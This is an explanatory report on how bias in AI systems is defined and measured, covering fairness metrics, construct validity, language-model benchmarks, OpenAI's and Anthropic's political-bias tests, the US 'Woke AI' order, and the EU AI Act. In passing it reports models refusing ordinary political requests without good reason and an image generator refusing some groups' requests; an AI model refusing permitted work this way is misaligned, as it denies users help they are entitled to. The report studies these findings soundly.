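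Emergent bias can appear after testing ends. A tester checking the medical residency match in the 1950s might have compared men with women and found no problem. The later harm fell on couples, so repeating that comparison every year would not have revealed it. Testers would also have needed to record who was applying as a couple.

Averages can also match while a system excludes people because of a disability. Suppose an employer uses a timed computer game to select half of its applicants. Among 100 disabled applicants, 10 have a hand tremor and fail because they can't click fast enough, although the job doesn't require fast clicking. Of the other 90, 50 pass, so the disabled group's pass rate is 50%, the same as everyone else's.

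Schwartz and colleagues use the US legal term "screen out" for this problem. They warn that checking whether groups perform equally well may fail to detect it, and that removing group differences may not prevent it. The remedy may be an individual change, such as letting an applicant take a different test.

Equal averages don't guarantee that a system treats similar individuals alike. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe "individual fairness", which does require this, but they point out that people disagree about who counts as similar. For example, people might disagree about whether two applicants with the same income are similar if one of them supports three children. Schwartz and colleagues describe counterfactual fairness as giving a person the same decision they would have received in a different demographic group. Someone then has to decide what else about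 the person would have been different, such as whether a woman would have had a higher salary if she had been a man.

### Does the number measure what it claims to?

Jacobs and Wallach trace many unfair results to a mismatch between what developers want to measure and what they do measure. They borrow the term "construct" from social science for something nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness. Developers infer it from things they can observe, such as past payments. The resulting number has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to.

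A measure should also be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of language models as judges, links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A perfectly reliable measure can still be biased, because its errors may be systematic.

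Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The bank could check its creditworthiness score for each:

| Aspect | Meaning | A check the bank could make |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The results look plausible | Do people with steady incomes and few debts usually score well? |
| Content validity | The measure captures the construct fully | Does default at a high interest rate show how someone would handle an ordinary loan? |
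| Convergent validity | It agrees with other measures already shown to be valid | Does the score agree with a careful manual review? |
| Discriminant validity | It does not pick up unrelated things | Do scores follow district more closely than people's finances would explain? |
| Predictive validity | It predicts related facts that the model did not use | Do high scorers also pay their rent on time? |
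| Hypothesis validity | It supports well-founded theories about the construct | Do scores fall after people lose their jobs? |
| Consequential validity | Using it has acceptable effects | What happens to a district where most people score badly? |

Construct validity is a matter of degree, so the bank would have to weigh the answers together. Agreement between two measures is weak evidence of validity if both have the same flaw. COMPAS counts "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years" as reoffending, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests.

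Arrests are a poor measure of crime because police don't catch everyone who commits a crime and sometimes arrest people who didn't. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two districts commit new crimes, but police arrest two-thirds of those who do in one district and one-third in the other. The recorded rates of new crime would be 20% and 10%. A model could predict these arrest rates exactly and satisfy predictive parity while treating the more heavily policed district as twice as dangerous.

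Universal Credit, a British benefits system, had a simpler fault. It measured each person's income over monthly periods that depended on when they had applied. Someone paid a £1,000 salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money they needed. Jacobs and Wallach suggest checking whether the measured income stays the same whenever the month begins, which might have revealed the fault.

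Fairness is also a construct, and people dispute its meaning. Jacobs and Wallach argue that ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different ideas of fairness. Predictive parity expresses the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, and equalized odds the idea that groups should face comparable errors. Jacobs and Wallach object that the mathematics hides this choice of values from the people the choice affects most. It can, but the impossibility theorems have also made the choice harder to deny, because a developer can no longer promise both.

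### What NIST and value-sensitive design add

NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for its AI Risk Management Framework, covers fairness and bias in Measure 2.11. NIST suggests starting with the kinds of harm a system could do and the groups it could affect. An organisation should then quantify those harms, using a general metric "if appropriate" and others it develops with the affected communities. At the bank, fruit pickers might suggest measuring how often the software records their seasonal income correctly.

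NIST also recommends looking within groups and at their intersections. The model approves 240 of the 300 good borrowers in B, or 80%. If 200 of them are men and 100 are women, it might approve 180 of the men (90%) and only 60 of the women (60%). Comparing A with B would not show this. Some groups may be too small for reliable percentages, but NIST advises organisations to consider biases that affect small groups or single individuals. It specifically includes disability and the screening out of disabled people.

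The organisation should define how large a difference it will accept and what it will do if the difference is larger. Experts who know the setting should investigate the causes of substantial gaps. NIST sets no numerical limits, so the bank could look at its results first and then report only that equalized odds holds. This would be harder if the bank followed two suggestions elsewhere in *Measure*, to document the metrics it considered but did not use and to record the risks it will not or cannot measure. It would be harder still if the bank had to choose its metrics before seeing the results.

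Value-sensitive design's empirical studies can include people who are missing from the data. Suppose interviews show that another 500 people in B, and 100 in A, wanted a loan but never applied because they could not use the bank's online form. Counting them, the bank lent to 560 of the 1,100 people in A who wanted a loan (51%), but only 380 of the 1,500 in B (25%). The ratio falls from 0.68 to 0.5, although the model has not changed. The bank could test whether the online form kept people from applying by accepting paper forms at a random half of its branches and comparing how many people from B apply there and at the other branches.

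## Bias in the output of language models

A lending model gives each applicant a score or a decision, so an auditor can count approvals and compare groups. A large language model (LLM) produces text instead. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing to continue the text it receives, and people use it to draft letters, summarise documents and answer questions. The definitions of bias from ISO/IEC, Schwartz and colleagues, and Friedman and Nissenbaum predate the widespread use of these models. Auditors can apply these definitions to generated text, but without some of the quantities that made bias measurable.

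### No correct answer and no selection rate

Suppose the bank asks a language model for a short story about a bank manager. The manager can be a man or a woman, and neither is an error, so there is no true value from which to calculate statistical bias. There is no selection rate either, because nobody has applied for anything. But if the bank asks for 100 stories and the manager is a man in all of them, most people would suspect a bias, even if each story is unobjectionable on its own.

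This pattern could arise if the model always picks the likelier option. If 80% of the bank managers in the training text are men, such a model will make the manager a man in every story. The size of the measured bias depends on the comparison an auditor chooses. The share of men in the stories is 20 percentage points higher than in the training text, 30 points higher than among the country's real bank managers if 70% of those are men, and 50 points higher than in an equal split.

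Researchers can avoid the problem by testing a model's decisions instead of its text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscrimEval, a test in which researchers ask a model whether to approve a loan or a job application. They change only the person's age, gender or race and compare how likely the model is to answer yes. This suits a bank that lets a model make decisions, but it misses harm in the wording. For example, a model might write refusal letters that all report the right decision but tell men how to qualify next year and advise women to ask their husbands to apply.

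### What the three frameworks offer

ISO/IEC count representation as a kind of treatment, so the refusal letters are biased under ISO/IEC's general definition. But ISO/IEC list stereotyping, denigration and erasure as impacts that people may perceive as unfair, not as types of bias. An engineer can therefore report that the letters differ without deciding whether they stereotype women. However, under the same definition, a model that wrote equally insulting jokes about every nationality would denigrate people without being biased, because it would treat every nationality alike.

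*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the generative AI companion to NIST's main framework, lists "harmful bias or homogenization" as one of 12 risks. This risk covers the amplification of historical, societal and systemic biases, and unequal performance for different groups or languages. NIST gives the example of image generators that showed too few women, racial minorities and disabled people when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. Some generators had difficulty avoiding a stereotype even when the user explicitly asked for something else.

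Homogenization means that outputs are too uniform, as with the 100 male managers. It is an unusual addition to a definition of bias because it may not involve any comparison between groups. NIST warns that the same few models underlie many products, so one model's faults can spread to all of them. If one bank's model undervalues fruit pickers, they can apply to another bank, but this will not help them if every bank uses the same model. Outputs can also become more uniform when developers train a new model on too much machine-written text, because some kinds of content can disappear from its output. NIST calls this "model collapse". If the lost content concerned a small group of people, the result would be what ISO/IEC call erasure.

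NIST also explains why people disagree about whether a disparity is harmful. Harm means making someone worse off than some baseline, and the right baseline is often unclear. Suppose the bank's staff used to answer 80% of questions in English correctly and 65% of those in Spanish. A chatbot replaces the staff and gets 95% and 70% right. Spanish speakers are better off than before, but the gap has grown from 15 points to 25. NIST's examples emphasise cases where someone is worse off than they would have been without AI, because these are unambiguous. Spanish speakers would be worse off in this sense if the chatbot answered only 60% of their questions correctly.

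Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of emergent bias fits language models well in two respects. They advised designers to plan for a system's likely uses and state its limits, but people use the same language model for poetry, tax advice and job references, so a mismatch between the model and its users is hard to avoid. The model's knowledge can also become outdated after training, like that of the medical program that could not incorporate new discoveries about AIDS. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of unfair discrimination fits less well, because it requires that someone lose a good or an opportunity, or receive a bad outcome. A demeaning story takes nothing tangible from its subjects, so anyone who calls it biased in this sense has to argue that being demeaned is itself a bad outcome.

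### When groups should be treated differently

Many tests of language models count any difference in how a model treats groups as a fault. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and found that 32 gave higher scores to models that treated groups alike. A model could get a perfect score on these by ignoring which group people belonged to.

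A language model can give wrong answers if it treats all groups the same. For example, the US military draft has applied only to men. A US shop that bans headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. Wang and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases "difference awareness".

They tested it with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions should be answered by distinguishing between two groups and half by treating them alike. Four sets were descriptive, with answers that depend on facts such as laws or employment figures. The other four were normative, with answers that depend on values. One normative question describes a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair, and asks which of them it would be more harmful to assume had not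 understood a discussion. The correct answer in the key is the man in the wheelchair, because that assumption matches a stereotype.

The researchers used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness shows whether the model makes distinctions only where it should:

contextual awareness = right distinctions / (right distinctions + distinctions where groups should be treated alike)

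A model that picks the right group on 600 of the first 1,000 questions, and wrongly picks a group on 200 questions outside that set, scores 60% on difference awareness and 75% (600/800) on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b looked fairest on older benchmarks, scoring at least 95%, but seldom scored above 75% on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers instructed three of the larger models to be unbiased, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation could then say that neither sex was.

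Newer models still have the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, on the same four normative question sets. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. They therefore had each model decide whether group membership mattered in the case before answering the question. Of the five ways of prompting they compared, this one gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

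The gain had a drawback. One set of questions is about whether there should be extra efforts to raise the representation of Black or white Americans in an occupation. The correct answer in the key is extra efforts for Black Americans where they are underrepresented, as among college teachers, and equal treatment where they are not, as among sewing machine operators. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched the key. The third column can be calculated from the other two, since each kind of question makes up half the set.

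| Instruction | Agreed when key distinguished | Agreed when key treated groups alike | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 44.0% | 60.4% |
| Be unbiased and avoid stereotypes | 4.8% | 100% | 52.4% |
| First decide whether group membership matters | 89.7% | 14.0% | 51.9% |

The model treated the groups alike almost every time under the second instruction and distinguished between them almost every time under the third. Neither instruction helped it identify the cases in which group membership mattered. In the first step of the split task, it classified group membership as relevant in 96.7% of cases, although it was relevant in only half. When the researchers supplied the correct classification for that step, overall agreement rose to 85.9%.

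These figures only partly support the idea that models default to equal treatment. Without special instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna made too many distinctions on the questions about jobs and too few on those about stereotypes, where it agreed with the answer key on only 17.2% of the questions that called for a distinction. Better evidence comes from seven smaller models whose inner workings Zhang and colleagues could examine. They identified artificial neurons, the units that make up these models, associated with each of the two principles. In six of the seven models, the neurons associated with equal treatment were more active than the others in over 70% of cases.

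Difference awareness is compatible with ISO/IEC's definition of bias. A model that correctly says the draft applied only to men treats the sexes differently, but ISO/IEC could call this desired bias because the model's objective is to answer accurately. The results show what can go wrong when someone measures bias as any difference and tries to minimise it. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Luna would look almost free of bias after the instruction that reduced its difference awareness to 4.8%.

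A benchmark therefore has to specify which differences a model should recognise. Its designers can look up the answers to descriptive questions, but they have to take a side on normative ones, and many people would reject the benchmark's answers on affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept this, and suggest that users choose the question sets whose values they share and avoid averaging the scores.

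### From benchmarks to real use

A model that scores well on a benchmark may not behave well in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues note this uncertainty about their own questions and about most benchmarks. People seldom give a language model three options and ask for a letter, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions do not necessarily match what it writes when it can answer freely. The researchers therefore recommend using their scores to compare models, not to measure fairness in absolute terms. Their questions also reflect mostly American or Western norms.

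They suggest checking indirectly, by seeing whether models that do well on one of the eight sets also do well on the others. If so, the scores may carry over to further tasks. But all eight sets use multiple-choice questions, so the agreement could come from skill at that format.

A bank could test a benchmark's predictive validity by having ten models reply to the same 500 real enquiries, changing only the customers' names, and asking people to rate how helpful each reply is. If the models with the best benchmark scores also had the smallest unjustified gaps between groups, the benchmark would be useful for choosing a model. The result would apply only to replies to bank customers, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own enquiries.

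### Political slant as an official meaning

In July 2025, the US government adopted a different meaning of "unbiased". President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
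- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not take political sides or manipulate their answers to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. The order's text restricts only the models that agencies buy, although Michigan Public (2025) reported it as a ban on contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias.

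The definitions from ISO/IEC and from Friedman and Nissenbaum mainly concern how a system treats people, while the order mainly concerns the views a system expresses. A model could describe men and women in identical terms and still favour one party's tax policy. Some cases involve both. One of the order's examples is a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. This is a systematic difference in treatment, which Friedman and Nissenbaum would probably also call unfair discrimination.

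Elsewhere, the order conflicts with NIST's vocabulary. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. In 2022, Schwartz and colleagues had used both concepts to explain bias, with institutional racism as a leading example of systemic bias. Suppose someone asks a government chatbot why few people in the district the bank shunned have loans, and it answers that lenders avoided the area for decades because of its residents' race. If the records show this, the truth-seeking principle seems to require the answer, but a strict reader of the neutrality principle might object to it. A defender of the order could reply that stating a documented fact does not manipulate a response. This is the more natural reading, but officials would still have to decide what counts as documented history and what counts as ideology.

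The order's best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. Wang and colleagues begin their paper with a similar failure, the racially diverse Nazis produced by Google's Gemini. Trump blamed such images on DEI, while Wang and colleagues blamed an inability to tell fair distinctions from harmful prejudice. Both could be right, since a developer may have wanted more diverse pictures and used an instruction too crude to exclude historical subjects.

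### From the order to contracts

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". The rules apply to every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where OMB only encourages agencies to follow them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

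Agencies must ask each seller for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can also ask for more, such as the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation or the results of bias tests. OMB mentions testing pairs of prompts on political topics but does not specify a test or a passing score. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order it should charge the seller the cost of removing the system.

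Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies must revise these contracts before extending them, but only where practicable. In OMB's defence, Trump had told it to avoid excessive prescription and to let sellers comply in different ways. This flexibility makes sense because there is no agreed way to measure political bias, but it could lead two agencies to opposite conclusions about the same model.

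The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has drafted a standard contract clause to apply the principles. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), this draft names DEI as an ideological dogma that AI systems may not favour. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that a June revision made this part stricter by requiring contractors to ensure compliance, not just make commercial efforts to ensure it. A reseller would then be responsible for the slant of a model it did not build and may be unable to change. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of *Comments on Proposed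 GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement submitted on behalf of firms that sell to the government.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias

Two developers published their own tests in the months after the order. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explained its method in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025). It has three steps:

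1. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each. The versions range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through a neutral question, to emotionally charged conservative wording.
2. It defined five forms of bias. A model can dismiss the user's viewpoint, amplify the user's political stance, present political opinions as its own, cover only one side where several are legitimate, or refuse a political question without good reason.
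3. It had another model, GPT-5 thinking, score each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), using detailed instructions and model answers for comparison.

OpenAI tested only its own models. The worst scores among its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderately biased on charged ones, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. When the models were biased, they mostly expressed personal opinions, covered the topic one-sidedly or amplified the user's emotions. Even OpenAI's reference answers scored above zero, so the test provided no example of perfect objectivity.

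OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This estimate is more relevant to everyday use than a benchmark score, but it is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If one response in 500 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 5% of the political ones.

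Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" at the time. Anthropic's stated aim is to treat opposing views with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The testers gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. The two requests in a pair took opposite political sides, so one might ask for an argument for the Democrats' health-care policy and the other for the Republicans'.

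Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded each pair of answers on three measures: whether the two were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of responses. Anthropic later corrected Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure on this second measure from 28% to 35%. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time.

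These models all have successors now. The test conditions also differed between companies, since the Claude models ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can appreciably change the results, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference.

Using a Claude model to grade Claude could also bias the results, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. Some of that agreement may be due to chance. If each grader judged 90% of pairs even-handed, they would agree on 82% by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.56. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most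 about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair down because the answers were not equally substantive.

Anthropic measures even-handedness by comparing how a model treats two sides, which resembles ISO/IEC's difference in treatment. OpenAI compares each answer with a standard of objectivity, which is closer to Danks and London's definition of bias as deviation from a standard. A model that inflamed liberals and conservatives equally could do well on Anthropic's measure but would do badly on OpenAI's.

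A third approach is to ask users. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. After a small change to the prompt, users saw many models' answers as more neutral and trusted them more. Perceptions matter to a company that wants users to trust its product, but they don't show whether an answer is accurate, because users may see a true answer as slanted if it contradicts their own side.

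The political tests can also conflict with difference awareness. A model that recommends extra efforts to help Black Americans become college teachers gives the right answer according to the benchmark. In an ordinary conversation, OpenAI's grader could mark the same answer down as a personal political opinion, and an official applying the executive order might call it ideological. A model that declined to choose would probably do better with the grader and the official but would fail the benchmark.

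### Is correcting a disparity itself a bias?

The order's case against correcting group disparities has roughly four steps:

1. People rely on AI models for accurate answers.
2. A developer who changes how often a race or sex appears in a model's output is following a view of how society ought to look.
3. People disagree about that view, and users may not know that it has affected the answer.
4. The change is therefore a systematic departure from accuracy in favour of an ideology, which is a bias.

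This is convincing for pictures of Vikings, because there are historical facts to get wrong, but less so for the 100 stories about bank managers. All the managers in the stories were men, although 30% of the country's bank managers are women. Adjusting the model to produce 70 men and 30 women would make the stories as a whole more accurate. Even an equal split would be 20 percentage points from the real figure instead of 30. Some corrections therefore bring the output closer to society as it is, and the second step of the argument is false for them.

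The usual reply is that leaving a disparity alone is not neutral either, because a model's uncorrected output already reflects its developers' choices about training text and further training. Wang and colleagues add that ignoring race or sex means ignoring past discrimination, which makes it easier to blame present gaps on innate differences instead of unfair starting points. They note that medical models that ignore race can be worse at correcting for racial disparities than models that take it into account.

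This reply shows that a developer cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing, but not which correction is right. Someone who accepts it could still prefer 70 men to 50, or object to a developer making the choice in secret. The order allows ideological judgements that users request or can readily see, and lets sellers meet this requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions. Disclosure would let a customer who thought an equal split unfair choose another model, but it would not settle whether the split is fair.

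Sometimes a developer can leave the choice to the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" does not specify the doctor's sex, so Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". The bank's model could likewise ask whether the manager in the story should be a man or a woman. This works for one sentence or character, but few people would want to answer questions about the sex, age and race of everyone in a novel, so the developer would still have to choose a default.

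## Bias in law, standards and audits

How a law or standard defines "bias" determines who must look for it and what they must do when they find it. The European Union (EU) requires suppliers of some AI systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people. New York City requires employers to publish a ratio of selection rates. US federal officials have been moving away from the idea that a rule can discriminate without anyone intending it.

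### The EU AI Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, imposes several duties concerning bias but does not define the word. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring people and assessing creditworthiness. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as an employer or bank that uses the system, has fewer.

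Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training and testing data for possible biases. This requirement covers only biases likely to affect people's health and safety, damage their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

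This duty depends on what a bias is likely to do, and it doesn't fully match any of the three definitions. Galaxy-sorting software is biased in ISO/IEC's sense, but Article 10 wouldn't require anyone to examine it. A factory robot might learn from its data to underestimate its distance from every worker. It treats nobody unfairly, so Friedman and Nissenbaum would not call it biased, but Article 10 could apply because people might get hurt. The bank's bias against fruit pickers is harder to classify. EU law does not prohibit discrimination by occupation as such, but if most of the fruit pickers came from one ethnic group, rejecting them could be indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact.

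The European Union adds in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act, that biases can be inherent in data, especially historical data, or can arise once people use a system in the real world. The first kind resembles Friedman and Nissenbaum's preexisting bias, and the second resembles their emergent bias.

Two other articles deal with bias during use. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operations. This happens when the bank's software refuses loans to fruit pickers, who then never appear in its records as good borrowers. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of "automation bias". This is the only kind of bias whose meaning the articles explain, and Article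 14 describes it as relying too much on a system's output.

None of these articles limits how large a difference between groups may be. A provider whose software rejects 12% of qualified men and 17% of qualified women has to decide whether the gap is likely to lead to prohibited discrimination.

### Later deadlines and sensitive data

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st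 reading/single reading*, 2026). The amendments added definitions of small and medium-sized companies, but the Act still does not define bias.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply will mostly be exempt from them unless their providers significantly change the design. A provider could therefore release a biased hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years, but redesigning it to remove the bias might bring it under the act. The exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities, and ordinary discrimination law still applies to exempt systems.

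The amendments also changed the rules on testing. To find out whether software treats ethnic groups differently, someone usually has to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of such "special categories" of data, which also include health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Under the new Article 4a, the provider of a high-risk system may use special categories to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and meets several conditions:

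- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the provider limits reuse, keeps the data secure and controls who has access
- no other party receives the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- the provider records why it needed the data

Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems, under the same safeguards. The reason, given in recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that deployers' actions and systems that are not high-risk can also cause harmful bias. The legislators thus recognised a source of bias that Article 10 could miss because it focuses on the provider's data. They also stated that the extension creates no duty to test. An employer may use applicants' ethnicity to check a hiring tool for bias, but this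 provision does not require it to.

According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that any such use remain strictly necessary and within clear limits. This conflicts somewhat with ISO/IEC's specification on unwanted bias, which requires developers to supply group membership alongside the training data when it is identifiable. A European provider who followed that requirement for ethnicity without checking the conditions in Article 4a could break the law.

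### The European draft standard

Article 10 sets goals for providers but gives few details of how to meet them. European standards bodies are writing standards to supply those details. If the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised". Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A definition in a harmonised standard can therefore affect what the law requires in practice.

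The draft on bias is prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* ("pr" means the text is not yet final). DIN, the German standards body, began its part of the project in November 2024, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists an English version of the 2026 draft. According to its abstract, the draft sets requirements for assessing and treating bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from algorithmic factors such as design choices. These correspond to two of ISO/IEC's three groups of bias sources, but the third, human cognitive bias, does not appear in the abstract.

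The draft also resembles ISO/IEC's documents in addressing unwanted bias. Its abstract refers to bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", judged by what they specified for the system, in the context of the AI Act. This is more specific than ISO/IEC's wording about a system's objectives because it identifies whose wishes count. Smith described the specification on unwanted bias as a parallel development by the international and European bodies, which makes the overlap unsurprising.

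The phrase could conflict with Article 10. Suppose a provider specifies that its hiring tool should prefer people with ten years of continuous employment, and the tool then ranks carers returning to work below everyone else. The provider and the employer both wanted this, so on a literal reading the bias isn't unwanted. But most of the carers may be women, and Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination, whether or not the provider wants them. The words "in the context of the AI Act" suggest a better reading, in which a provider cannot validly specify something the law forbids. The final standard would be safer if it stated this explicitly.

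### Should committees decide?

Some critics of the AI Act object to leaving questions about bias to standards bodies. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right in the EU, and courts normally decide when someone has violated it. If standards bodies specified which groups to test, or how large a gap between them to tolerate, they would partly decide the same question. The experts who write standards come from national standards bodies, and many work for companies that the rules will affect. Voters can't remove them, and job applicants seldom have the time or money to attend years of technical meetings.

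Defenders of standards reply that legislators cannot write a test procedure for every kind of software, and that companies need to know what to do. In *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the standards body Danish Standards describes standards as a way to turn legal requirements into concrete processes. The EU cited the late arrival of standards as one reason complying with the act had been harder than expected. A harmonised standard also creates only a presumption of conformity, which a court can reject. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect the right to non-discrimination can obtain the documents they need from the authorities that supervise AI products.

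The reply works well for procedures, such as testing each group separately and keeping the results. It is weaker for limits on unequal treatment, because most companies will stop looking once they have met the standard, and few rejected applicants will go to court to challenge the presumption. A committee could avoid the problem by requiring providers to report the differences they found and why they accepted them. Legislators and judges would then decide which reasons are good enough.

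### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes the reason for a decision from its effects. Programming software to reject women would be disparate treatment, while a neutral rule that disproportionately harms them can count as disparate impact, even if nobody intended the harm.

A difference in results alone does not make an employer liable for disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a disparate impact case goes through three stages. Suppose a bank requires applicants for cashier jobs to have worked continuously for five years, and 60% of male applicants but only 39% of female applicants meet this condition.

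1. The rejected women must show that the rule causes a disproportionate effect. Here, women pass at 65% of the men's rate.
2. The bank must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, perhaps because cashiers without recent experience make more mistakes.
3. If the bank succeeds, the women can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative with less effect on women that the bank refuses to adopt, such as accepting any five years of experience.

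The first stage resembles ISO/IEC's definition of bias because it requires only a difference between groups. The other two stages are closer to Friedman and Nissenbaum's question of whether the grounds for a decision are reasonable. NIST's systemic bias overlaps with disparate impact, since both cover harm from ordinary rules. However, a practice can be systemic bias in NIST's sense and still be lawful.

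Schwartz and colleagues reported that courts apply no uniform test at the first stage, so it is less precise than it looks. A company can compute its figures correctly and still not know whether a judge would find them sufficient.

The two rules also limit what a company may do about a disparity. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to prohibit employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, sex and some other characteristics. An engineer could make the bank's selection rates equal by setting the pass mark at 70 for men and 62 for women, but the bank would then be committing disparate treatment. ISO/IEC suggests using different classifiers for different groups, which is reasonable for a medical test but could be illegal for a US employer. The bank can usually drop the five-year condition for everyone instead.

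### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The effects are clearest in education. In July 2026, the Education Department ended a decades-old standard when it stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The department then warned schools that considering race in discipline policies is illegal, even if pupils of one race are suspended more often (Ma, *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*, 2026).

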